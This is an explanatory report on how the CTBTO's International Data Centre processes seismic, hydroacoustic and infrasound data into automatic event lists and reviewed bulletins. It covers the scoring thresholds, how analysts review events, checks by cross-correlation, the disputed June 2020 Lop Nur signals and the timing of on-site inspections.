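P waves reach even distant stations within minutes, and primary stations must send their recordings within five minutes, according to the requirements that Coyne and colleagues reproduce. Sound in the ocean is slower, at roughly 1.5 kilometres a second, but still covers 5,000 kilometres in a little under an hour. An hour after an event, the IDC therefore has most of the data that its primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations will record from it, and uses those data for SEL1. Nearly all the infrasound has yet to arrive, and the IDC has not yet requested data from the auxiliary seismic stations.

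### Requests to auxiliary stations

For each event in SEL1, the software can calculate when the waves should have passed a given auxiliary station, and so which segment of the recording to request. According to CTBTO, it sends its requests automatically, and only to selected stations. *Effectively Are IMS Auxiliary Seismic Data Used in IDC Automatic Processing?* (Pearce, 2013) quotes the IDC's draft operational manual, which gives the purpose of the requests as "to confirm the validity of events and to improve the location estimates". The manual refers to events in any earlier list, so an event that first appears in SEL2 may also lead to requests in time for SEL3.

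CTBTO's description does not give the rule for selecting stations, but geometry indicates which ones would help locate an event. If all the primary stations that recorded the event lie to its west, an event slightly farther east and slightly earlier would give them almost the same arrival times, so the error ellipse is long from east to west. If the ellipse extends 60 kilometres to the east and west and 15 kilometres to the north and south, its area is π × 60 × 15, or about 2,800 square kilometres. Another station in the west would hardly change this, but one in the east would reduce it, because the wave from a closer and earlier event would arrive there noticeably sooner. If data from the eastern station cut the 60 kilometres to 20, the area would fall to about 940 square kilometres.

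That would just meet the goal that negotiators set in 1995, an uncertainty of less than 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius of 17.84 kilometres, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The report recommends detections from at least two of the four quadrants around an event, and preferably from three or four.

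The planners of the auxiliary network looked for stations that would fill such gaps, and favoured earthquake zones, mining regions and existing stations. NORSAR's *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (1995) compares several designs by simulation. With 100 auxiliary stations, the network met the goal in the interior of every large landmass except Antarctica, but not along the edges of continents or in the oceans. With 130, it met the goal on nearly all land, and 150 brought only marginal gains. The treaty provides for 120. NORSAR warned that the simulations were optimistic, partly because they assumed a fully calibrated network.

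A request can still fail to help if the station is out of order, the wave is too weak to see there, or the program does not use the arrival. Pearce therefore set out to measure how often requested data helped locate the same event in a later list, and how much they shrank the ellipse. A comparison with all the auxiliary data would show whether the software had requested data from the right stations.

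### How far infrasound travels before each list

Coyne and colleagues' travel-time model for infrasound uses three average speeds: 330 metres a second for distances up to about 130 kilometres, 295 from there to about 2,200 kilometres, and 303 from there to about 6,700 kilometres. Multiplying speed by time gives the greatest distance from which each list could include infrasound.

| Time since the event | Greatest distance | Infrasound stations within that distance, on average |
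|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,060 km | 0.4 |
| 2 hours | 2,120 km | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | 4,360 km | 6 |
| 6 hours | 6,540 km | 13 |

The last column is calculated as if the 54 certified stations were spread evenly over the globe. Its figures are upper limits on how many stations detect the event, since wind noise hides many weak signals.

An event that only infrasound stations record needs two of them to enter an automatic list. On the same assumption, the wave reaches the second station after about two and a quarter hours, so an SEL2 issued much earlier would leave out most such events. Issuing it after four hours allows time for the wave to reach several more stations and for processing. An explosion high in the atmosphere, which may shake the ground very little, could be missing from SEL1 only because the wave had not yet reached a second station.

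### Late data and changes between lists

SEL3 adds whatever else has arrived by then. A station that loses its communications link can keep recording, and the network's rules require seismic stations to store at least seven days of data, on site or at a national data centre. The required share of data is more than 98% overall and more than 97% on time, so the designers allowed for a small share to arrive late.

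Some data arrives much later than six hours, too late for SEL3, but can still reach the analysts. *IDC System Specification Document* (Harris and Lober, 2014), written at the US laboratory Sandia for the centre's new software, requires the IDC to accept recordings at least ten days after a station made them. The software must also distinguish data that a station has but has not delivered from data that it never recorded.

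Because each pass repeats the association with more arrivals, an event in SEL1 may not appear in SEL2 or SEL3. For example, SEL1 might build an event from P waves at two arrays. If an auxiliary station supplies a third arrival, the event stays in the list, its estimated location moves and its ellipse shrinks. But the new data may instead produce a competing event that fits one of the two P waves better. The program then assigns that arrival to the competing event, and the original event drops out because it has only one array left.

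An event can also appear for the first time in SEL3. If one of the two arrays has a broken link for five hours, the event has too little evidence for SEL1 and SEL2. The IDC then has no earlier listing from which to request auxiliary data, although the 2014 specification lets analysts request the data themselves.

### How the IDC scores an event

What counts as too little evidence depends on a points system, the *event definition criteria*. An event earns points for each measurement that the program used to locate it. Coyne and colleagues give these weights:

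| Signal | Arrival time | Direction | Slowness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First P wave at a primary array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Later seismic wave at a primary array | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| First P wave at a primary three-component station | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Later seismic wave at a primary three-component station | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hydroacoustic signal | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
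| Infrasound signal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Any wave at an auxiliary seismic station | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights roughly match how much each measurement helps. Arrays measure direction far better than three-component stations do, so their directions count twice as much. For infrasound, direction counts more than time, probably because winds make travel times hard to predict.

An event needs at least 3.55 points to enter SEL1, SEL2 or SEL3, and at least 4.6 to enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The REB also requires at least three primary stations, as Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, confirm. Here "primary" includes the hydroacoustic and infrasound stations. Some combinations score as follows, with only the first P wave at each seismic station unless the table says otherwise:

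| Evidence | Score | Automatic lists | REB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One array and ten auxiliary stations | 1.8 | No | No |
| One array and one three-component station | 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2 | No | No |
| One array, with both P and S waves | 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3 | No | No |
| Two arrays | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 | Yes | No |
| Three three-component stations | 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 | Yes | No |
| One array and two three-component stations | 1.8 + 2 × 1.4 = 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
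| Two arrays and one three-component station | 2 × 1.8 + 1.4 = 5.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Two arrays, both with P and S waves | 2 × 3.3 = 6.6 | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, the REB needs a separate rule about stations because two arrays can collect plenty of points from successive waves of the same event while observing it from only two places.

The thresholds seem to be based on these scores. The lower one is just below the score of two arrays, and the higher one is exactly the score of one array and two three-component stations. That combination qualifies under Coyne and colleagues' wording, "4.6 or above", but not under Qorbani and colleagues' "> 4.6". The first version seems more likely to be intended, since it would explain the choice of such an unusual number.

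Relying on three three-component stations also calls for caution for a mathematical reason. With the depth fixed at the surface, an event has three unknowns: latitude, longitude and origin time. Three arrival times are just enough to determine them, so many sets of three unrelated arrivals will still fit some location. The only check is these stations' rough estimates of direction and slowness. Two arrays supply six measurements for the same three unknowns, and a third station adds at least one more.

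Auxiliary stations add no points to an event's score, however many of them record it. This is in slight tension with the manual's aim of confirming that events are real, because an auxiliary arrival at the predicted time may well persuade an analyst but cannot put the event over the threshold. The rule is probably meant to keep scoring consistent. The IDC has auxiliary data only where it has requested them, so if they counted, an event's score would depend partly on the centre's own earlier guesses.

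### Why the automatic lists have the lower threshold

Suppose two arrays and a three-component station recorded an earthquake, but the software mislabelled the wave at the three-component station and left it out. The event scores 3.6. It enters SEL3, where an analyst can find the missing arrival and raise the score to 5.0. If SEL3 had the REB's threshold, the event would be left out of the list before anyone looked at it.

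The lower threshold also lets in more false events, because two arrivals match by chance more easily than three. Analysts can reject a false event after looking at the recordings, but to find an unlisted one they have to search the data. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that, even with the lower threshold, only about 60% of REB events start from an event in SEL3, and the rest come from other searches. For a government that reads SEL3 without its own analysts, the low threshold is a disadvantage.

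The points system also ignores how likely each station was to detect the event, and changing the threshold would not fix this. This is why the false event in north-west Africa could enter SEL3. Kitov instead weights each station by how often it contributed to past REB events near the same place, so stations that rarely detect events there cannot form an event on their own.

### The signals of 22 June 2020

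Very small events can fail to meet either threshold, and this became a diplomatic problem in 2026. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at the Lop Nur test site. Yeaw said the event was very unlikely to be anything other than a single explosion.

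The treaty organisation issued a statement on each of those days. In the first, CTBTO (2026) said its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear weapon test explosion at that time, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. In the second, CTBTO (2026) said the network had detected "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the detecting station as PS23, a primary station in Kazakhstan.

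The two statements are compatible because the network can detect a signal that is too weak to show what caused it. CTBTO said that it can currently identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and that these two events were far below that level. It concluded that, with these data alone, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

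China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, nevertheless cited the first statement on 11 February to rebut the accusation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). But finding no identifiable test means only that there was no test large enough for the network to identify. The US claim is also poorly supported, since it draws a firm conclusion about the cause from signals that CTBTO considers insufficient for one.

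Under the scoring rules, such signals would not reach a bulletin. If PS23, which is an array, was the only station with usable signals, an event would score 1.8 points from a P wave, or 3.3 from a P and an S wave together, both below the 3.55 threshold. An event with only one station could not have entered the REB whatever its score. The location would also be doubtful, because CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart and a location from a single array can be wrong by much more than that, as NORSAR acknowledged of its own.

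Kitov found only one REB event in the region that day, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 UTC. It came 80 minutes after the alleged test and about 400 kilometres from the coordinates that CTBTO gave. It is almost certainly the earthquake that the US Geological Survey recorded at 6:38 p.m. Chinese time (10:38 UTC). In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, the Washington think tank CSIS considers that earthquake unlikely to be related to the test site. CSIS found no other sign of an event at Lop Nur in the earthquake databases it searched, and its satellite images were inconclusive.

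The REB is an unreliable record of events this small. Kitov estimates from more than 5,000 events in and around the region since 2003 that it is complete only down to about magnitude 4. An event of magnitude 2.75 makes waves about one-eighteenth the size of those from a magnitude 4 event.

Kitov also searched the recordings with waveform cross-correlation, which compares new signals with those of known events nearby and can detect events about ten times weaker than the standard method can. Kitov took the date from news reports and could not tell whether it was in local time or UTC, so the search covered 21 to 23 June. The search found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, but no analyst had reviewed them. Most fell in working hours and in places with a history of earthquakes or mining, which suggests that many were industrial blasts. In earlier trials, IDC analysts who reviewed lists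 made this way had added 50% to 70% more events that met the REB's criteria. So the bulletin also misses events for which the recordings contain enough evidence, because the standard software does not find that evidence.

Lowering the threshold to 3.3 points would catch signals like those at PS23, but many of the additional events would be false. The automatic lists would include an event whenever the software found an apparent P wave followed by an apparent S wave at any one array, and the software often mislabels waves and picks up coda.

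A larger explosion can also produce a very small signal if the test is *decoupled*, meaning that the bomb explodes inside a large underground cavity that weakens the waves. Washington alleges a test of this kind. According to Kitov, a cavity of about 20 metres in radius could hide an explosion of around 1,000 tonnes, although radioactive gas might still escape through cracks in the rock. The 500-tonne figure therefore cannot be a guarantee for decoupled tests. In April, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told reporters that it was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. On 30 September, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its own detection of decoupled tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026).

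Recordings of an event left off the lists stay in the archive, so CTBTO could describe the signals more than five years later. Kitov, Rozhkov and colleagues point out in *New applications at the IDC for SHI Expert Technical Analysis* that the special studies a state can request under the treaty may improve the estimates of such an event's time, place and size. If the recordings are too weak to show what caused the event, the next step would be an on-site inspection, which is not yet available.

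## How analysts turn the last automatic list into the reviewed bulletin

The last automatic list (SEL3) for 1 September 2019 had 174 events, and the reviewed bulletin (REB) for the same day had 82. Thirteen of those 82 were not in SEL3, according to *Summary Analysis of IDC XSEL for Month of Sept 2019* (Brogan, 2020), a report prepared for Sandia. So 69 of the 174 automatic events reached the REB. The other 105 were false, duplicated other events or had too little evidence.

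Qorbani and colleagues divide the analysts' work into five stages. In the first pass, an analyst goes through SEL3 event by event. Analysts then look for missing events, first with two programs and then by eye. A lead analyst reviews the result, and the last stage is a quality check for errors and inconsistencies across the bulletin.

### The first pass through SEL3

The analyst works in a program called ARS, which displays the recordings as traces with time running from left to right. The height of the line shows how the ground, water or air moved. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (Bobrov, Kitov and Zerbo, 2011) reproduces such a display for a magnitude 3.4 aftershock. It has seven traces, one for each station, each with its own filter because the noise differs between stations. A list beside the traces gives the onset times the analyst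 picked.

For each event, the analyst first checks whether the waves are there. If they are, the analyst moves badly timed onsets, corrects wrong phase names and removes arrivals that belong to something else. The analyst also checks stations that should have recorded the event but are missing from the list, and adds any waves the software missed. If too few arrivals remain, the analyst rejects the event.

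IDC rules limit how far an analyst may move an automatic onset without creating a new detection, according to *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise on the performance of waveform cross-correlation* (2026). The limit presumably exists because a large move means the analyst has picked a different signal.

The analyst then runs the location program again with the corrected arrivals. Coyne and colleagues report that analysts leave out the directions and slownesses measured at seismic stations once they have more than six arrival times from primary stations. For an event 6,700 kilometres away, a 10-degree error in direction shifts the calculated location sideways by about 1,000 kilometres, while a one-second error in arrival time shifts it by about 20 kilometres. The analyst needs the directions when there are only two or three stations, but with seven good arrival times they are more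 likely to make the location worse.

A better location also improves the magnitude estimate. After the review, the software steers each array's beam towards the corrected location and measures the size of the wave again.

### Mixed and split events

CTBTO says analysts have to sort out two kinds of error made by the software. It may combine signals from two events into one (a *mixed event*) or turn the signals of one event into two (a *split event*).

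Suppose a large earthquake has two aftershocks, A and B, and B happens 10 seconds after A and 60 kilometres farther east. P waves from distant events cross the surface at about 20 kilometres a second, so the 60 kilometres change the gap between the two arrivals by 3 seconds. B's wave therefore arrives 13 seconds after A's at stations far to the west, and 7 seconds after A's at stations far to the east.

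Now suppose the software detects only A's waves at the western stations and only B's at the eastern ones, and assigns all the arrivals to one event. The eastern arrivals are 7 seconds too late for A. But an event 70 kilometres west of A, at 3.5 seconds after noon, fits all the arrivals, because its waves take 3.5 seconds less than A's to reach the western stations and 3.5 seconds more to reach the eastern ones. SEL3 would then list one event where nothing happened and omit both A and B.

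This error produces no misfits, so the analyst has to find it by noticing a second onset in the western traces, 13 seconds after the first, and perhaps a faint one in the eastern traces, 7 seconds before the one the software found. With all four sets of arrivals, the analyst can build an event for each aftershock.

Split events often come from a single earthquake and its echo. When an earthquake happens 100 kilometres down, some of its P wave travels up, reflects off the surface and follows the direct wave to the stations. This reflection, called pP, travels roughly 200 kilometres farther at about 8 kilometres a second, so it reaches every distant station about 25 seconds after the direct wave. The association program can misclassify these echoes as the P waves of a second earthquake in nearly the same place, 25 seconds later.

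An analyst who sees the same gap on many traces will rename the second set of arrivals pP, attach them to the first event and delete the second event. The correction also gives the earthquake's depth, which is hard to determine from P arrival times at distant stations. Nobody can set off a bomb 100 kilometres underground, so a reliable depth can rule out an explosion. For this reason, Graham and Le Bras single out pP among the phases that analysts contribute.

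### Looking for events that SEL3 missed

After the first pass, the analysts have a corrected version of SEL3, which still lacks any event that the software didn't build. They then review events suggested by two programs that the IDC calls scanners, NET-VISA and a version of Global Association. An analyst checks each suggested event against the recordings, just as for events in SEL3.

The analysts then manually scan arrivals that the software detected but did not assign to any event, and check the traces for waves it did not detect. This is slow because most unassigned arrivals are noise or coda.

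Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, trace one event that analysts had to restore, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake near the coast of central Chile. Eight of the network's seismic stations detected it. Global Association built the event in SEL1, but it was missing from SEL2 and SEL3, even though those later lists had more data.

The likely cause is that the station software had given the wave the correct phase name at only one of the eight stations. At the nearest stations, the first wave rose slowly out of the noise, which makes it hard to time and classify, though distant stations recorded the event clearly.

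Wang and colleagues then checked how often the software had recognised Pn in 4,845 earlier events from the same area. Pn is a P wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle and arrives first from events at least a few hundred kilometres away.

| Station | Arrivals that analysts named Pn | Arrivals that the software named Pn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, Argentina | 600 | 412 | 69% |
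| PLCA, Argentina | 3,204 | 2,009 | 63% |
| LPAZ, Bolivia | 1,913 | 130 | 7% |

At LPAZ, analysts had therefore been correcting the same mistake for more than a decade. The IDC could use records of such corrections to retrain its station software, and a repeated error should be easier to fix than an occasional one.

### The second review and the Late Event Bulletin

A lead analyst checks the locations, arrivals and other measurements of the events that the first analysts saved. After the final quality check, the list is the LEB. The IDC then applies the stricter threshold to the LEB to get the REB.

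An event can enter the LEB in any of these ways, according to Graham and Le Bras:

- at least three seismic stations in different places recorded a wave that helps to locate it;
- at least two infrasound stations did;
- at least two hydroacoustic stations did;
- the analysts consider the event to be of particular interest.

Qorbani and colleagues add that combinations of these station types also count. Unlike the REB's criteria, the LEB's rules do not use points or require primary stations. If two primary arrays and one auxiliary station record a small earthquake, it scores 3.6 points under the REB's criteria. Three stations recorded it, so it enters the LEB, but it cannot enter the REB. An explosion in the air that only two infrasound stations recorded also scores 3.6 and enters only the LEB.

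The last criterion would allow analysts to keep, for example, a weak signal from a former test site even if only two stations recorded it. The published summaries do not define "particular interest", so two analysts might well apply the criterion differently.

From 2000 to 2020, the LEB had 818,394 events and the REB 666,465. About 152,000 events, or nearly one in five, passed a human review but did not reach the REB. If the IDC deleted these events, their arrivals would look unexplained, and a program or a later analyst might use those arrivals to build a false event. Keeping the events also helped the developers of NET-VISA, who needed a record of small events to estimate how likely each station is to detect one. If a government later asks about a particular day, the IDC's experts can start from an event that an analyst has already examined.

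Having two bulletins also separates two questions that a single list would confuse: whether an analyst thinks an event happened (the LEB), and whether enough primary stations recorded it to meet an agreed standard (the REB).

### What changes in the arrivals

Graham and Le Bras compare the arrivals of REB events from 2000 to 2020 with those in SEL3:

| Change | Share of arrivals in REB events |
|---|---|
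| Already attached to the same event in SEL3 | 73% |
| Given a new time | 47% |
| Given a new phase name | 32% |
| Added | 23% |

These groups overlap because an analyst may both retime and rename the same arrival. The first and last rows add up to 96%, and the remaining 4% are probably arrivals that SEL3 had attached to a different event. Some of the 23% comes from events that SEL3 missed entirely.

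So the software usually puts an arrival with the right event but often gets the details wrong. The figures cover only events that reached the REB, so they leave out arrivals in the false events that analysts threw out. Including those arrivals would make the software look worse.

The 47% doesn't measure how far the analysts moved the onsets. The timing uncertainties given earlier, 0.685 to 1.72 seconds for automatic picks and 0.12 to 1.07 seconds for analysts' picks, give some idea of how much more precise analysts' picks tend to be. The ranges overlap, so an analyst's pick of a faint wave may be less certain than an automatic pick of a clear one.

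For the clearest waves, the analyst's pick is almost six times as precise as the automatic one. If timing were the only source of error, least squares would give the analyst's pick about 33 times the weight. But the location program also allows for errors in the travel-time tables. If these amount to one second, the total variance falls only from 1 + 0.685² = 1.47 to 1 + 0.12² = 1.01, and the weight rises by about 45%. Better picks therefore have a limited effect unless the IDC also has better models of wave speed. Adding a missing station or removing a wrong arrival will often improve a location more.

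### Rules, training and agreement between analysts

The IDC has had *Analyst Instructions* since at least April 2012, along with a manual on its processing methods. Graham and Le Bras group the rules under three aims. Quality covers the details of each arrival, such as its time and phase name. Consistency means, for instance, that the magnitudes from different stations should agree. Completeness means analysts should not leave out small events, which are by far the most numerous.

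The IDC's published descriptions of the review give little detail about training. The centre employs associate analysts and lead analysts, and its planned new software includes a separate system for training them on prepared data. The second review probably also trains associates, because they get their mistakes back with corrections.

The best available evidence on how closely two analysts would agree on the same day's data is a test from September 2024, though it compares teams rather than individuals. In *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues compared the REBs for 15 to 17 September with a baseline bulletin for the same days, which an experienced team had made independently several weeks later.

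| | Target | Magnitude 4.0 and above | Magnitude 3.5 and above | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the baseline | | 63 | 169 | 238 |
| Events in the REB | | 62 | 172 | 251 |
| Baseline events also in the REB | at least 98% | 61 (96.8%) | 156 (92.3%) | 215 (90.3%) |
| REB events not in the baseline | at most 4% | 1 (1.6%) | 16 (9.3%) | 36 (14.3%) |
| Shared events with overlapping error ellipses | at least 96% | 59 (96.7%) | 144 (92.3%) | 193 (89.8%) |

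(Two percentages in the last column come from the poster's counts, because the 16.7% and 89.4% that it prints do not match them.)

The two teams agreed well on larger events. The REB missed the first target by one event, finding 61 of 63 when 62 would have been enough. Agreement fell for smaller events, and about one in seven of all the events in the REB was not in the baseline. Saragiotis and colleagues argue that comparing bulletins at low magnitudes is not meaningful, because the number of events grows so quickly there. A small difference in judgement can indeed decide whether many of these events are included. But the review depends most on judgement when events are faint, so the lower agreement figures are more informative about analysts.

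The ellipses are less reassuring than they seem, because both teams worked from the same recordings and their locations should have been much closer than two independent estimates would be. For 22 of the 215 shared events, the ellipses did not touch, so the teams must have used different arrivals or read them differently.

The test has other limits. Analysts also produced the baseline, and nobody knows which team was right about the 36 extra events. The matching software leaves out events recorded only by infrasound or hydroacoustic stations, although Wang and colleagues report that most of the events analysts add are infrasound events. Analysts who know an experiment is under way may also take more care than usual.

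### Checking the finished bulletin by cross-correlation

After the analysts have finished, an independent reviewer does a *spot check* of the bulletin, looking for strange locations and for large events that are missing or false (Dricker, 2023, *Web Based SCT*). The reviewer has software that uses waveform cross-correlation, the method that Kitov applied to the signals of June 2020. The IDC can use more than 600,000 past REB events for comparison, according to *Spot check of seismic and infrasound data and products at the IDC* (Kitov, 2021).

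The method relies on the fact that two earthquakes in nearly the same place produce waves of nearly the same shape at a given station. If *m*(*k*) is the recording of a known event, the *master event*, and *s*(*k*) a new stretch of recording of the same length, their correlation is

*C* = Σ *m*(*k*) *s*(*k*) / √[ Σ *m*(*k*)² × Σ *s*(*k*)² ].

*C* is 1 if the two waveforms have the same shape, whatever their amplitudes, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The software slides the master's waveform along the new recording and declares a detection where *C* is unusually high. It can therefore find a wave too weak to trigger the STA/LTA detector.

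To build an event, the program subtracts the master's known travel time to each station from the arrival time detected there, which gives a separate estimate of when the new event happened. If the estimates from at least three stations agree to within six seconds, the program accepts the event. Bobrov and colleagues chose six seconds because the method works only within about 50 kilometres of the master. Over that distance the travel time changes by up to 2.5 seconds, so estimates from two stations on opposite sides may differ by up to 5 seconds. Global Association has to allow dozens of seconds, which makes chance matches much more likely.

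They tested the method on the aftershocks of an earthquake in western China on 20 March 2008. With ten master events, it found 126 of the 141 aftershocks in the REB and 71 possible new ones. A lead analyst had time to review 40 of the 71 and built 37 new events that met the REB's criteria. For two others, the analyst could find no signal by the usual methods. The last of the 40 was a known earthquake some 2,000 kilometres away, which the program had misidentified as an aftershock because its three stations lay close together and in line with both places.

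The 93% success rate is probably too high for all 71 events, because the analyst started with those that had the most stations. Still, the REB had clearly missed at least 37 aftershocks. In the North Atlantic, the same technique added 26 events to a sequence for which the REB had 38, according to *Comprehensive recovery of a weak aftershock sequence in the North Atlantic using waveform cross correlation* (2017).

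The REB has also missed larger events. CTBTO researchers reported in 2012 that it lacked five events from the first 24 hours after a large earthquake, although all seven stations in their study had recorded each of them. The largest had a magnitude of 4.95, about the same as North Korea's 2013 nuclear test. Aftershock sequences are hardest for analysts because hundreds of events overlap in the recordings. A state willing to wait for an earthquake in the right place might also find the aftershocks a good time to hide a test.

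Brogan's (2020) Sandia review, *Review of IDC XSEL for Sept 1, 2019*, reached a very different result. Brogan examined all 318 events that the IDC's cross-correlation software had produced for that day. Of these, 83 matched events in SEL3 or the REB, and Brogan confirmed 80 of them. The other 235 were supposedly new. For each arrival, Brogan checked whether the wave came from the predicted direction at the predicted slowness, and in doubtful cases looked at recordings from local stations outside the network. Brogan confirmed only 14 of the 235.

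Even that count is too high, because six of the 14 events relied on the same two Australian arrays, one station fewer than the REB requires. Brogan also had to move several others by 10 degrees or more. So at most eight of the 318 events should perhaps have been in the REB, compared with the 82 it did include.

The two tests applied the method under different conditions. In China, the program worked on one dense aftershock sequence and ignored correlations below 0.2. The 2019 list covered the whole world, and many of its false events have correlations below 0.01 at every station. Brogan also lacked data from two stations and had no recordings for the last four events, and a human reviewer could not see a real wave that was weaker than the noise. These gaps are too small to explain 221 failures. On an ordinary day, the REB seems to miss far fewer events than the aftershock studies suggest.

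Any estimate of how many events the analysts missed depends heavily on the settings of the check, such as the permitted time difference between stations. *Spatio-temporal evolution of low-magnitude seismicity before the May 24, 2013, Sea of Okhotsk earthquake* (2026) reports 23 new events in one 12-hour period when that difference was 0.25 seconds, and 74 when it was 5 seconds.

The same study treats REB events that the method fails to match as poor and probably unreliable, since their arrivals are weak. That inference is risky because a real earthquake can fail to match if it lies too far from any master event or if the rock slipped in a different direction. A failed match is a good reason for a reviewer to recheck an event that analysts saw in the recordings, but not to delete it.

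Cross-correlation also cannot check places where the IDC has never recorded anything. Bobrov and colleagues found that 98.6% of about 250,000 shallow REB events had another REB event within 50 kilometres. The other 3,618 had none, and the first nuclear test at a new site in a quiet region would probably have none either. For such an event, the IDC still depends on its ordinary detectors and on the analysts who scan the traces.

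## Who needs the results, and what delays the reviewed bulletin

The IDC issues its lists to governments, not to the public. All states parties have a right to the data, but the treaty text published by CTBTO requires them to keep confidential any information the organisation gives them in confidence. Qorbani and colleagues note that authorised users in the signatory states can access SEL3, the LEB and the REB. Researchers can apply for the stations' recordings through a separate scheme, which had 60 users in 13 countries at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO.

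A government with no seismologists has a right to the data and can receive SEL1 an hour after an event, but it cannot tell which entries are false. Its first usable list is probably the REB. CTBTO has been trying to reduce the number of such states, and 17 have set up or revived a national data centre since its programme began in 2022. Tsunami warning centres need the recordings themselves, because even SEL1 comes too late for them. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed tsunami warning agreements with CTBTO.

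### The first hours at a national data centre

Suppose SEL1 lists a magnitude 4 event near a former test site. Staff at a national data centre can download the recordings and check whether the waves are really there. They can add recordings from their own country's stations and other networks and locate the event again, using software that CTBTO supplies. In effect, they do a first review of the event themselves, days before the IDC's analysts reach it. They can also model how the wind would carry radioactive gas from the site to work out which radionuclide stations to watch.

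Most of this checking finds nothing to report. *Technical and scientific activities of the Belgian Data Centre* describes the equivalent work on radionuclides. In 2024 the centre examined 325 particle measurements that the IDC had flagged, about six a week. It considered most of them irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest.

Governments may soon have another early check on known test sites. NORSAR's *threshold monitoring* estimates the largest event that could have happened at a given place and time without the network detecting it. It doesn't depend on an event list, so nobody has to wait for analysts. The IDC already uses it internally, and in August 2025 CTBTO planned to open it to outside users after converting the archived data.

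If the event still looks suspicious, a government can ask the state concerned to explain it. Once the treaty is in force, that state will have 48 hours to reply. An automatic list is probably enough to justify such a request, because asking for an explanation is not an accusation.

### Public statements before the review

After North Korea's second nuclear test, on 25 May 2009, CTBTO issued a public statement while its analysts were still working. According to the statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*, governments had the first data at 02:24 GMT, about an hour and a half after the explosion. Updates followed within two and four hours, and then a technical briefing. The word "announced" in the title attributed the claim that the explosion was nuclear to North Korea. CTBTO also promised an update "if and when" it had detected and analysed radioactive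 gas.

CTBTO could safely publish all of this early. Analysts might later revise the location or magnitude, but CTBTO would not have to withdraw a verdict.

The CTBTO went further in October 2024, when two earthquakes in Iran set off rumours of a nuclear test during the conflict with Israel. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)*, from the Indian exam-preparation site IAS Gyan, reports that the executive secretary quickly called them natural and similar to earlier earthquakes in the area. The treaty leaves judgements about the nature of an event to states, but there was a good case for making this one. The comparison with earlier earthquakes could draw on years of reviewed bulletins, and waiting for that day's REB would have given the rumours more time to spread. But if analysts had then found something odd, the organisation would have had to retract a reassurance, which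 is much harder than correcting a magnitude.

### The inspection timetable

The strongest reason for a fast REB is the on-site inspection. Article IV of the treaty sets these time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state receives the inspection request | 6 hours after the request |
| All other parties receive it | 24 hours after the request |
| The accused state gives its explanation | 72 hours after the organisation asks for one |
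| The Executive Council votes | 96 hours after the request |
| Inspectors arrive at the point of entry | 6 days after the request |
| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |

An inspection needs at least 30 votes in the 51-member Council. Before the vote, the head of the organisation must give members any additional information available from the monitoring network.

If a government requests an inspection 12 hours after an event, based on SEL3, the Council must vote within four and a half days of the event, and inspectors must arrive within six and a half. An REB that takes two days would reach Council members well before they vote, but one that takes ten might come out three and a half days after the inspectors arrive.

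A request based on SEL3 could also send inspectors to the wrong place. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across, but in the March 2009 test of the association programs, automatic locations differed from the analysts' by nearly 100 kilometres on average. The requesting state also takes a risk. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge that state for the preparations and suspend its right to make another request.

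A careful government would therefore wait for the REB, so each day the REB is delayed postpones the inspection by a day. With a two-day REB, inspectors could arrive by the eighth day after the event, and with a ten-day REB by the sixteenth. Underground nuclear explosions produce xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can seep up through the rock. Half of it decays every 5.2 days, so the eight extra days would leave about a third as much to find. Argon-37, for which the organisation is building a new measuring system, has a half-life of 35 days and would lose only about 15% over the same period.

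Coyne and colleagues confirm that the inspection deadlines helped determine how quickly the IDC must issue its products. But no state can request an inspection until the treaty is in force, so a slow REB does not delay any inspection today.

### Two days, four to six, or ten

The IDC's target for completing the REB is ten days during the present provisional operation and two days after the treaty enters into force, according to Qorbani and colleagues. In CTBTO's general description of the centre, analysts finish within two days. This matches the second target and probably describes the planned service, so the longer time of four to six days reported in 2008 does not mean that the review has since become faster.

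That older CTBTO figure is still the most recent dated one for actual practice, but it is not a current measurement. The ten-day target is an upper limit, so many bulletins may come out sooner, though we can't tell how many from the target alone.

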